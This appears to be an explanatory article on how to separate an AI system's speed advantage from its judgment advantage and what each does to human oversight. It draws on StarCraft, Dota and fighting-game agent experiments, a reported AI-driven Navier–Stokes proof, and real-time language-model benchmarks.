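# Speed and judgment as sources of AI strategic advantage, and what each does to human oversight

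## What speed and judgment mean, and how to tell them apart

An AI system that competes with people in a game, a market or a war can win by acting sooner and more often than they do (a speed advantage) or by making better choices (a judgment advantage). Most systems that win have some of both. Knowing how much each contributes helps in assessing how well a system plans. It also helps in supervising the system, because people lose control of fast systems and clever systems for different reasons.

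An AI might beat a strong human player at a real-time strategy game, in which two players build armies and fight over one map without taking turns, through either speed or judgment. With speed, it might win the deciding battle by giving ten orders a second, pulling each damaged tank out of range just before it explodes and sending it back a moment later. Its plan of attack could be mediocre. With judgment, it might give fewer orders than the human but scout early, work out that the human is building aircraft, and arrive with an army that can shoot them down. Both games end in a win for the AI, but in a rematch, extra time to think would help the human a good deal against the fast AI and perhaps hardly at all against the one with better judgment.

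### Reaction time, action rate and tempo

Speed can be measured in more than one way. Reaction time is the delay between an event and the agent's response to it. For a language model, most of that delay is the time it takes to compute an answer. Action rate is the number of actions an agent takes per unit of time, which players of games like StarCraft count in actions per minute (APM). A system can be slow by one measure and fast by the other. For example, a model that computes for twenty seconds and then issues forty orders at once reacts slowly but averages 120 actions a minute.

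Raw counts also mix easy actions with hard ones. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) looked at how professionals play StarCraft II, the game in which DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten two of them. Korzekwa observed that a person can perform a hundred actions in ten seconds much more easily when a third of them come from holding down one key.

Military writers use "tempo" to mean the rate at which a force decides and acts relative to its opponent, and they often trace the idea to the US Air Force officer John Boyd. A headquarters that produces a new plan every twelve hours has a high tempo if its enemy needs two days, and a low tempo if its enemy needs three hours.

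The other measures are also comparative. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked what happens when an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor. Their interaction stays the same, and nobody could detect the change without an outside clock. If only the environment speeds up, the effect is the same as slowing the agent down. An experimenter can therefore remove a speed advantage by slowing the environment, without changing the AI. Researchers who test language models control this by choosing between a live clock, under which the environment keeps changing while the model thinks, and a paused clock, under which the environment waits. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, point out that a live environment becomes a paused one once the interval between its updates is long enough.

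More strictly, the speed advantage is the part of a side's lead that disappears when both sides get the same time and the same number of actions. The judgment advantage is the part that remains when both sides have the same time, number of actions and information, because that side makes better choices.

The definition has to include information because a card player who can see the other hand will win without being quick or wise. If both sides have the same thousand-page file and only the AI can read it before the deadline, the AI's lead comes from speed, because a longer deadline would erase it. If the human never receives the file, the lead comes from information, and a longer deadline would not help. The first case is common, since today's language models can take in several books in seconds, as *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes in its list of the advantages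 of digital over biological intelligence.

### People in, on and out of the loop

In most practical uses, the human is a supervisor rather than the opponent discussed so far. Writers on supervision describe the supervisor's position in relation to a "loop" of decisions. Suppose that software monitors an electricity grid and can cut power to a district to prevent a wider failure. With a human in the loop, the software cuts the power only after an operator approves. With a human on the loop, the software cuts the power by itself, and the operator can only watch and intervene, say by pressing a cancel button within ten seconds. With the human out of the loop, the software cuts the power and the operator finds out afterwards.

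These labels describe who has to press what. They leave open whether the pressing amounts to control, and for that a person needs three things:

- time to intervene before the decision takes effect;
- enough understanding of the situation, and of the machine's proposal, to spot an error;
- the authority to refuse, and the willingness to use it.

An operator who receives 500 requests an hour has about seven seconds to review each one. An operator with a single request and plenty of time may still be unable to tell a sound proposal from a bad one. Another may see the error but let it pass because the last colleague who overruled the software had to explain the resulting blackout to a minister. In each case the approval is nominal because the operator lacks the time, information or willingness to refuse. A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when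 other evidence shows that it is wrong. It can spoil a decision even when the operator has ample time and authority.

Speed most directly reduces the time supervisors have to intervene. Better machine judgment makes the system harder to understand, because its errors become rarer and harder to see. It also makes supervisors less willing to overrule the system, because refusing one that is usually right starts to look reckless. Slowing the process can restore some of the control lost to speed, but it may do little for a supervisor who cannot follow the machine's reasons, so it helps to measure the two advantages separately.

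### Splitting a lead into two parts

The definitions suggest the test: make time and actions equal, and see how much of the lead remains. To put a number on "how much", researchers often use the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score E, with a win counting as one and a draw as a half, is

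E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Turned round, the same formula gives the lead that a given score implies:

D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

Equal players have a D of zero and score 50% each. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a score of about 91%. The scale is useful because percentages compress large differences near the top. Going from 50% to 60% takes 70 points, while going from 90% to 99% takes more than 400.

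In a hypothetical match, an AI plays a human professional at full speed, with no restrictions, and wins 80% of the games, a lead of about 241 Elo points. The organisers then impose an action-rate cap, which limits the AI to as many actions in a set period as the human takes. The AI now wins 60%, a lead of about 70 points. By this test, about 170 points of the original lead were due to speed.

A second team of organisers leaves the AI uncapped and slows the game down for both sides, so that the human has time to do everything worth doing. The AI still wins 70% of games, a lead of about 147 points, so slowing the game has reduced its lead by only 94 points.

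| Condition | AI's score | Elo lead | Points due to speed | Points left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no restrictions | 80% | 241 | – | – |
| AI capped at the human's action rate | 60% | 70 | 170 | 70 |
| Game slowed for both sides | 70% | 147 | 94 | 147 |

The same AI's lead over the same human is thus mostly speed by one test and mostly judgment by the other, and neither team has made a mistake. The results differ because speed and judgment interact. The value of extra actions depends on how well they are chosen, and some choices are worth nothing to a player too slow to carry them out. Suppose the AI's best manoeuvre is to attack three places at once, and the human at full speed can defend only one. Under the cap, the AI can no longer run three attacks, so its lead loses the manoeuvre's whole value, including the value of having picked the right three places. In the slowed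 game, the AI still runs all three attacks, but the human has time to defend two places. The part of the manoeuvre's value that survives is counted as judgment, although a player limited to human speed could not have used that judgment in the full-speed game.

There are also smaller distortions. A cap slows the AI's actions but leaves the human as rushed as before, so the AI still benefits from the human's rushed mistakes, and that benefit is counted as judgment. A cap can also push an AI into a style of play it never practised, which makes speed look more important than it was. The slowdown gives both players more time to think, and the AI may use that time better.

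Averaging the two results would credit speed with 132 points, a figure that does not describe any game that has been played. Anyone who divides an advantage between speed and judgment has to say which test they used, and the test should suit the purpose. An organiser who wants a fair match has reason to prefer the cap. The slowdown is more useful for asking whether a human supervisor could keep up if the process ran more slowly.

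Either way, the measurement needs many games. If each score in the first comparison came from a hundred games without draws, the 170-point figure would have a 95% margin of error of about ±110 points. A hundred games per condition would be too few to establish that the two tests disagree, but a thousand would be enough.

### When speed turns into better choices

Computer chess is hard to classify under these definitions. Both players get the same time on the clock and make the same number of moves, so any advantage the machine has must count as judgment. But that advantage comes largely from the speed of the machine's internal calculations. A chess program searches through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and a faster processor lets it search further ahead before its time runs out. On a slow enough chip, the same program would miss traps that it now finds.

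Computer scientists call a method of this sort an anytime algorithm. It can give an answer whenever someone stops it, and the answer tends to improve the longer it runs. Hutter used such algorithms to argue that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial". He also noted that the benefit of extra speed has limits. In noughts and crosses, any computer can find the perfect strategy, so a faster machine gains nothing. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no feasible computer could search the game to its end, so more time can still help. In messier problems, usually those that involve learning, many algorithms stop improving before they reach the best possible result, however long they run.

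The supply of new information sets another limit. If a mind speeds up and the world does not, it gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking. A general whose staff can think a thousand times faster still has to wait for the reconnaissance aircraft to come back. Hutter expected such an agent to become more reflective and make better decisions, but thought there might be a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

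The simplest way to measure the two is by what an opponent or supervisor can observe. If the human and the machine have the same time for each decision and the machine still chooses better, it has a judgment advantage, however it reaches its choices. When the internal process matters, a further test is to give the human much more time than the machine, such as an hour for each move against a second, which chess players call time odds. If the machine's lead disappears, it was using fast calculation to do something the human could do slowly. If the machine still wins with a hundredth of a second per move, giving people more time to think is unlikely to help.

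Judgment can also be converted into speed. A player who already knows the right answer can reply without searching for it, so good judgment may show up as a short reaction time. Korzekwa saw a trade-off between the two in StarCraft, where speed and good strategy can each partly make up for a lack of the other, but thought nobody knew how far this could go.

### Many copies, and Bostrom's three forms

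A thousand ordinary machines working side by side are harder to classify than one machine that thinks faster. The best-known vocabulary for the difference comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways in which an intellect could far exceed the human one. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many fields, far outstrips that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Hutter had already made much the same point about quality with animals: humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and nobody would attribute this to speed alone.

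*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the distinction with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. According to the guide, a crowd differs from one fast mind because it needs a task that divides into parts, loses time to communication, and cannot finish any single part sooner than its members can. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little faster than one.

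These handicaps affect copies of an AI system less than they affect a crowd of people. Genewein and colleagues explain that a digital system can copy its memory along with its program, so each copy starts with everything the original has learned, and that copies of the same model can share what they learn afterwards at high bandwidth. They also distinguish two ways of using extra computing power for thought. Depth means running a single chain of reasoning faster, which helps when each step depends on the last. Breadth means running many chains at once, which helps when there are many approaches to try and the one that works can be recognised with little computation.

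The definitions depend on whether "the same time" means the same elapsed time or the same total working hours. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI and a team of ten people each get one hour. The copies put in a thousand times as many working hours. If the people would do equally well with that many working hours, spread over months, the copies' lead comes from speed. If the people would still do worse, the copies have better judgment or a better way of combining it. A comparison that matches only elapsed time will therefore confuse the advantage of having more copies with better judgment.

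Bostrom thought that each of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the others, and so could indirectly reach the same results. The AI researcher Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, called this "an odd conclusion" as applied to an intelligence that is merely very fast. The doubt has some merit, because a mind that repeats its mistakes a million times faster is not obviously closer to correcting them. It does seem clear that a single system can have one form without another. An AI on deliberately weak hardware could think at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) raises this possibility as a limit on the safety of slow chips. Other definitions require both speed and quality. Genewein and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that an artificial superintelligence should reliably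 outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and should take a tenth of the time or less.

### Precision and undivided attention

Some machine advantages come from neither speed nor judgment. A human player steers with a mouse, and at high speed the pointer sometimes lands beside the target. An agent that sends commands directly to the game as coordinates never misses or hits the wrong key. Capping both players at the same number of actions doesn't remove this advantage, because some of the human's actions are mistakes or repetitions. The agent still gets more done because it executes its actions more accurately, not because it chooses better ones. A fair test has to remove this advantage separately, for instance by adding human-sized errors to the agent's aim, so that it isn't mistaken for judgment.

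Attention raises a similar problem. A person can look at only one part of a large map at a time and, as Korzekwa stressed, has to use actions to move the view. An agent that receives the state of the whole visible map at once saves those actions and also notices things the person misses. The saved actions count as a speed advantage, since a slower game would give the person time to look around, while access to anything the person could never have seen counts as an information advantage. The two are hard to separate in practice, so the safest course is to give the agent the same restricted view and make it use as many actions to move it.

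### The Navier–Stokes proof

A mathematical result from September 2026 is a test case for all of these distinctions. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026) reported that OpenAI set roughly 10,000 AI agents to work on the question and found after about 88 hours that such a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. OpenAI said a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million.

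The work took only 88 hours mostly because many agents shared it, though each agent also wrote faster than any person can. If 10,000 agents ran for the whole period, they put in 880,000 hours, which would take a single agent about a hundred years without a pause. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports an output of approximately 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. That comes to 13 million per agent, or about forty a second. In Bostrom's terms, the system was primarily a collective, and its agents sent one another 2.7 million messages.

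There is also evidence that quality mattered. Human mathematicians had had far longer than 88 hours, so a short deadline cannot explain why they had not finished. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than its GPT‑6 Astra, and reported a "step change" in performance. The company had also tried an easier relative of the problem, the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Nearly 100 agents settled a version of that question in about 50 hours. A small group of people could easily match those roughly 5,000 hours of work, so quantity explains much less of that result.

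The choice of strategy is harder to credit to the AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof relied heavily on an approach that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. They stacked an infinite series of well-behaved solutions so that the sum blows up, but the outside force this required was not smooth. OpenAI's agents got past that obstacle, as did Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who worked with several AI models on the Euler equations. OpenAI's staff also made important decisions. They moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result came in, gave them that result to build on, and had another AI tool collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others.

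To measure how much speed and judgment each contributed, someone would have to repeat the work with one factor changed. They could run the new model with a hundred agents, run 10,000 agents on the older model, or give a human team the same ideas and 880,000 working hours. OpenAI's account includes no such run for Navier–Stokes. Most likely, the model's judgment made the proof possible and the number of copies made it quick, but their relative contributions are unknown.

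The share may not have mattered much to a rival. OpenAI began on September 1, after hearing a rumour that it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge, and had its proof on September 5. Buckmaster has questioned whether their work helped OpenAI's models. The company denies having seen any of that work before it was released, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve the models. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, said that even a rumour that someone is working on a massive problem can now set off an AI effort large enough to overwhelm the original project before it has matured, and that researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

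## What action-rate caps on game agents have shown

Researchers have tested the effect of speed mostly in video games, because software can limit an agent to an exact number of actions and then run thousands of games. The most detailed evidence comes from StarCraft II. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, troops and research. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and require different strategies. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and ends when one side has lost all its buildings.

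In StarCraft, choosing which army to build is largely a matter of judgment. Fighting with it also takes speed, since a player who directs soldiers one at a time, a skill called "micro", can beat a bigger army that moves as a block. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the most successful earlier programs took tens of thousands of actions a minute or saw the whole map at once, yet none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player.

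### AlphaStar's ten wins

In December 2018 DeepMind's agent AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind announced the results on January 24, 2019. TLO played Protoss, which was not his usual race, but MaNa specialised in it.

DeepMind had restricted how quickly AlphaStar could act, and the raw counts looked fair. In the second game against MaNa, which Korzekwa examined closely, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa averaged 270. Over five seconds, AlphaStar peaked at a rate of 495 a minute, compared with 615 for MaNa.

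MaNa's busiest moment came early in the game, when he flicked back and forth between the workers and the main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's came near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. It concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemy units, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and kept its own army bunched up and out of dangerous spots. When Korzekwa padded a game against the computer with pointless clicks, the count rose from 50 actions a minute to 130, but the game went about as well as one without them.

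The useful comparison is therefore between action rates in combat. Korzekwa reviewed 15 replays of games between professionals and recorded the players' peak action rates over five-second periods. Outside combat, they often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute. In combat, most peaks fell between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa found nobody clearly above 400 to 450 after excluding orders to factories and empty clicks. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar passed 400 in combat 14 times and six times sustained more than 500 for over five seconds, with all of these actions accurate and no padding.

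An agent capped at a human's average action rate can still save its actions for the fights that matter. Raising the cap to a human's peak rate is not much better if the human reaches that peak through actions that serve no purpose. To equalise speed, the cap has to apply over short periods and reflect how fast people can act in battle.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but thought this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics assumed. Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat, the software that measured action rates was sometimes off by a few seconds, and forum users had suggested which fast players to study. More importantly, nobody replayed the matches with a tighter cap, so it is unknown how many of its ten wins AlphaStar would have kept.

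MaNa won one further game, played live in January against a version that could see only about one screen of the map at a time. This version had to use actions to move its view, and MaNa found a form of harassment that it never learned to handle. But it had also trained for less time than the agents that beat MaNa. It had as much training as the agents that played TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their practice games against the ones that later beat MaNa. AlphaStar may have lost because of the restricted view or because of the shorter training.

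### A tighter cap

Vinyals and colleagues described a new version of AlphaStar in October 2019. It could play all three races, saw the map through a camera view like a human's, and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It was also slow to react at times, because each action reached the game about 110 milliseconds after the observation behind it, and the agent decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later.

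The cap is looser than it sounds. According to a footnote in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a single agent action can include choosing a unit, an ability and a target, which the game may count as three actions. An agent at the cap could therefore reach almost 800 actions a minute on the game's counter. Moving the camera also uses up an agent action, although the game doesn't count it. In practice the agents averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute, depending on race, and human players averaged 165 to 205. The agents' highest peaks ranged from 571 to 823 and the humans' from 873 to 4,166, though the 4,166 probably came from holding down a key.

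These counts have the same weakness as the January ones, because they cover whole games rather than fights. Korzekwa's review of replays from summer 2019 is more reassuring. In games that players believed were against AlphaStar, its five-second peaks reached only about 380, and the highest came outside combat.

Even with these limits, the agent ranked above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 active players on the European server of Battle.net, the game's official online service, where it played anonymously. This put it in Grandmaster, the top league. An earlier stage of the agent, trained only to imitate human games, ranked above 84% of players under the same rules. The cap did not change, so the improvement came from making better use of a similar number of actions. Some of it was better strategy, and some was knowing which soldier to pull out of a fight. Both count as judgment here because they concern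 which action to take.

The agent seems to have been weaker against the very best players under the tighter rules. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on TLO's recent games and got 6,334 points. Their three agents scored 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. According to the game's rating model, TLO, who had lost 5–0 to the earlier version, would now have about a 54% chance of beating the best of them. However, TLO had been playing an unfamiliar race when he lost in December, and DeepMind had changed the camera, the maps and the training along with the cap. These results therefore can't show how much of the drop was due to the cap.

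The suspected AlphaStar accounts also made mistakes that strong humans almost never make. They walled themselves into their own bases, crowded their troops into bottlenecks and stuck with failing tactics. MaNa said a professional could still spot some of the final version's weaknesses.

### What happened when DeepMind varied the cap

Vinyals and colleagues also isolated the effect of the cap by training separate agents with no actions at all, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of the standard allowance, and with no limit. They then gave each agent an Elo rating based on 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. The table shows the ratings and the share of games that the agent with the standard cap should win against each of the others.

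| Cap, as a share of the standard | Agent actions allowed per minute | Elo rating | Expected score of the standard agent against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 | 91% |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | 67% |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | 51% |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | 68% |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 | 70% |

(The paper prints the Elo formula with *e* where the usual version has 10, and with *e* the last figure would be 59% rather than 70%. Other results in the paper fit the usual formula. An agent that had only imitated humans was rated 333 points above the strongest standard computer opponent that the team used, the "elite" bot. A gap of 333 points means 87% with a 10 and 70% with an *e*, and such an agent did in fact beat the bot 87% of the time.)

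The zero at the top is the fixed point of the scale, since an agent with no actions is the same as a bot that never moves. The first few actions raise the rating a great deal. An agent with about one action every two seconds was rated 542 points above the elite bot, enough to win 96% of games. Raising the cap from 10% to 25% of the allowance added 274 points, and raising it from 25% to 50% added 117.

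The gains stopped at 50% of the standard allowance. Doubling the allowance to 100% added four points, too few to distinguish from chance even with 11,000 games. Doubling it again made the agent 129 points worse, and removing the cap made it 148 points worse. The agent with a quarter of the standard allowance finished 27 points ahead of the uncapped agent.

The team did not expect this result. They tentatively suggest that an agent with plenty of actions concentrates on refining its micro and learns fewer strategies. This is plausible, because a new strategy usually works badly until an agent has learned all the steps, while a slightly faster retreat improves results immediately. But the team did not measure how varied the agents' strategies were, so the explanation remains a guess.

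The amount of training may be part of the answer. The agents in this experiment trained for 10 billion steps, or a little over two days at the team's stated speed of about 50,000 steps a second. The agents that played on Battle.net trained for 44 days. An uncapped agent has more options to explore at every moment and might need longer to learn them. If so, it could catch up or pull ahead with more training, but nobody has reported testing this.

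The experiment has other limits. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map. The paper gives a single rating for each cap and doesn't show how much it would vary if the team retrained the same agent. The test opponents were other AI agents, most of them early products of DeepMind's main training run. Humans tire, misclick and can watch only one fight at a time, so extra speed may well help more against them. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, at this level of training, AlphaStar could lose half its action allowance without getting noticeably weaker against other AI agents.

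### Slowing an agent after training

An agent trained under an action-rate cap can adapt to it. This makes the comparison with uncapped agents fair in one way, but it also means that the two kinds of agent learn different habits. The ratings show how good an agent can become with a given number of actions, but not how much of a particular agent's lead depends on its speed. To measure that, researchers have to slow down an agent that has already been trained.

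Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested agents against people in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. They used its Capture the Flag mode, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and players "tag" opponents to send them back to base. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%.

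The researchers then impaired the agents without retraining them and had them play against scripted bots of middling skill. Raising the average time to a successful tag to as much as 375 milliseconds did not change the win rate, but raising it to 448 milliseconds lowered the win rate to 85%. When they instead reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did, although their average margin in flags was about the same as people's.

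On this evidence, the agents did not depend on their fastest reflexes, but the test didn't slow them to human speed. They normally took 233 milliseconds to make a successful tag and humans averaged 627, so slowing the agents to 448 removed only a little over half the gap. The test also used scripted bots, which don't exploit hesitation as a good player would. On the other hand, some of the loss at 448 milliseconds may come from the sudden change rather than from slowness itself. The agents learned their timing at full speed, so a sudden delay spoils shots that they could have learned to take earlier if they had trained with the delay.

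Two professional games testers showed more clearly where the agents were weak. On a complicated map that never changed, they studied the routes the agents preferred, drew diagrams and agreed on ways to avoid those routes. After six hours of practice they were winning consistently. When the map changed with every game, that preparation helped little, and they won only 25% of the time. The agents were equally fast in both cases, but the testers won consistently only when they had time to study the agents, which were not learning from them in return.

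### Agents with human reaction times

A cap on the number of actions does not limit reaction time, which matters more in some games. In Dota 2, each of the five players on a team controls one hero, and a well-timed spell can interrupt an opponent's. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a set of five agents that beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019.

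OpenAI Five reacted in 167 to 267 milliseconds. Dota runs at 30 frames a second, and the agents received an update every fourth frame. An unexpected event could occur just before an update or up to three frames earlier. The agents then computed their response while the game ran for four more frames, so the action came five to eight frames after the event. People take about 250 milliseconds to react in laboratory tests, and probably longer during a game.

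OpenAI did not test slower versions, but the agents' record allows a rough comparison. In August 2018 an earlier version lost to two professional teams. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of contests between humans and AI, gives that version's reaction time as 200 milliseconds, about the same as the later version's. Between those defeats and the win over OG, the agents trained for many more months at roughly the same speed. They improved mostly in judgment, although the rules and the game also changed a little. The designers had also let the agents time an action to an exact frame, but the agents never learned to use this option.

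After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the agents for four days, and the agents won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, but the agents also won 99% of the rest.

Fighting games are a harder test, because the players stand close together and a punch lands within a fraction of a second. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained an agent that reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with over 200 for people. It knocked out each of ten highly ranked players more often than they knocked it out. One opponent found that crouching at the edge of the stage made the agent stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side. Agents trained with a delay of two or four frames were still fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 167 milliseconds.

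They suspected that the delay hurt learning as well as play, because a longer gap between an action and its result made it harder for the agent to work out which action had earned the reward. In a follow-up, *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) tried to fix this. They noted that people can catch a ball despite slow nerves because the brain predicts where the ball will be. So they gave the agent a second neural network that predicted the state of the game when the agent's action would take effect.

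The agents played Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. An agent with a 200-millisecond delay and no predictions lost all six games. With predictions, an agent won three games and lost five at the same delay, and won two and lost five at a slightly longer one. There were very few games, but they show that an agent at human speed had to anticipate its opponent, a skill the faster agent had never needed because it could watch and respond. Anticipation also takes computation, and with a 300-millisecond delay the agent had to predict so many steps ahead that its computer could not keep up with the game.

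### When speed keeps an agent from learning

A much simpler fighting game gives a starker example of the same point. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) trained agents against copies of themselves in a game with only a few moves. Some agents had no delay, and others had a delay of 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds. The agents without a delay learned to play purely by reaction. They did better than the delayed agents against an opponent that pressed buttons at random. But they failed completely against an opponent that stood still, while the delayed agents beat it in nearly every game.

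The timing of the moves may explain this. A basic attack takes three or four frames to land, and the attacker needs another 15 or 16 to recover. If both players have perfect reflexes, whoever attacks first risks a counterattack during the recovery, so waiting is safest. In training, two such agents both learn to wait, and neither learns how to start a fight. With a delay of 12 frames, an agent sees a punch too late to block it, so it has to guess what its opponent will do and sometimes strike first. Much longer delays don't help, because the agent is then guessing almost at random.

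The Footsies agents with no limit on their reactions learned a narrower way of playing, which is the closest thing to independent support for the AlphaStar team's explanation. The support is weak because nobody has shown that AlphaStar's uncapped agents narrowed in the same way. The Footsies agents were also small and faced very simple opponents, and a limit on reaction time is different from a limit on the number of actions. Still, the result gives designers a practical reason to restrict speed even if they don't care about fairness.

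Another 2026 experiment shows how such results can mislead. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, trained agents for Street Fighter II that made a new decision at different intervals. Those that decided every four frames, or 15 times a second, beat the game's scripted opponent 74% of the time. Those that decided once a second won all 100 games, because they found one move that the scripted opponent could not counter and repeated it. Against eleven characters they had not trained on, the once-a-second agents won 10% of games and the faster ones 14%, so neither had learned much about fighting in general. A rating against a weak or predictable opponent can therefore hide the disadvantage of acting slowly, which is a reason to treat the AlphaStar and Capture the Flag results with some care too.

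### What a cap leaves unequal

Even a well-chosen cap equalises only the rate of action. AlphaStar still had no mouse to slow it down, and it could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, which people can do only with prepared shortcuts. TLO, who advised on the limits and co-authored the paper, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve.

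In a separate test of agents trained only to imitate humans, those with a camera view beat the elite bot in 87% of games, while those that could see the whole visible map at once beat it in 96%. The difference is about 220 Elo points, more than AlphaStar lost when limited to a quarter as many actions. The two experiments used different agents and opponents, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that what an agent can see may matter more than how often it can act.

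OpenAI Five also had an advantage in coordination. Five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes and received almost identical information, including the health of every visible unit, which a human has to click around to find. Human teammates have to talk to each other to coordinate. Critics compared the agents' coordination to telepathy, and Canaan and colleagues cite one who noticed that the agents, despite ordinary reaction times, combined their abilities in ways that looked impossible for people.

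Canaan and colleagues list several more differences between AI and human players, including practice, prior knowledge, computing power, emotions and common sense. The difference in practice is especially large, since AlphaStar's December agents had each played for up to 200 years of game time. Capping their actions in a match doesn't limit how fast they gained that experience, so some of what counts as judgment in these results came from fast training. People have advantages too, such as knowing before they start that a fire is dangerous and a coin is worth picking up.

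Canaan and colleagues conclude that a match can be completely fair only if the machine is essentially a flesh-and-blood human. This is a strong argument against treating a win at StarCraft as proof of human-level intelligence. It is a weaker objection to measuring how much worse an agent plays with fewer actions or slower reactions, because an experiment can change those limits and keep everything else the same.

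Some researchers doubt that fairness is the right aim. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang, who approved of AlphaStar exploiting its superior control because DeepMind wanted methods for solving real problems, which have no limit on actions per minute. Korzekwa disagreed, arguing that everyone already knows computers are fast and that the interesting question is whether they make better decisions. An AI has to be tested at full speed to predict whether it will win, and slowed down to find out how well it plans.

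## Language-model agents when the clock keeps running

The game agents described so far were so quick that researchers had to slow them down to learn much about their judgment. Language models, by contrast, can be too slow. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, which can take many seconds. If the game keeps running, the character may die before a sensible answer arrives. Most tests of language models don't reveal this weakness because they are paused until the model answers. Since 2025, several research groups have kept the clock running instead, and some have run the same games with and without pauses.

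### How the tests keep time

Schneider and colleagues describe a test under a live clock as a loop. The game has a fixed update interval, and each round has four steps:

1. The agent receives the current state and starts thinking.
2. The interval runs out, whether or not the agent has finished.
3. If an answer is ready, the game carries it out. Otherwise the game applies a default action, such as doing nothing.
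4. The game moves to its next state, and the next round starts.

If an agent needs six seconds to answer and the game updates every two, the first two updates pass with default actions. The answer takes effect at the third, when the game has already changed twice since the agent looked at it. If the interval is ten seconds, the same agent answers in time for every update, so the game is effectively turn-based.

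The harm from a late decision also depends on what the agent does by default. In Snake, for example, a late agent usually keeps moving in its last direction, which may take it into a wall. An agent that stands still by default is safer in an empty room than in the middle of a road.

### Counting time in tokens

If the interval between game updates is measured in seconds, an agent's score depends partly on its hardware and on how busy the company's servers are. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, avoided this by measuring the interval in tokens. Their test suite, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, updates each game after the model has written a set number. A model writes at a fairly steady rate, so its running time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it writes. For the DeepSeek models they used, each token took about 0.047 seconds, and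 the number of tokens explained more than 99% of the variation in running time. An interval of 8,000 tokens therefore lasts about six minutes. When they repeated the games with a real six-minute clock, their agents ranked in the same order.

The method works less well for comparing models. A small model may write five times as fast as a large one, and a token count doesn't reflect that difference. Wen and colleagues warn that comparisons across models may be unfair. Token counts also leave out time spent waiting for other software. *Timely Machine* (2026) deals with this in text adventures such as Zork by giving each action its own delay, so an agent can run short of time without writing much.

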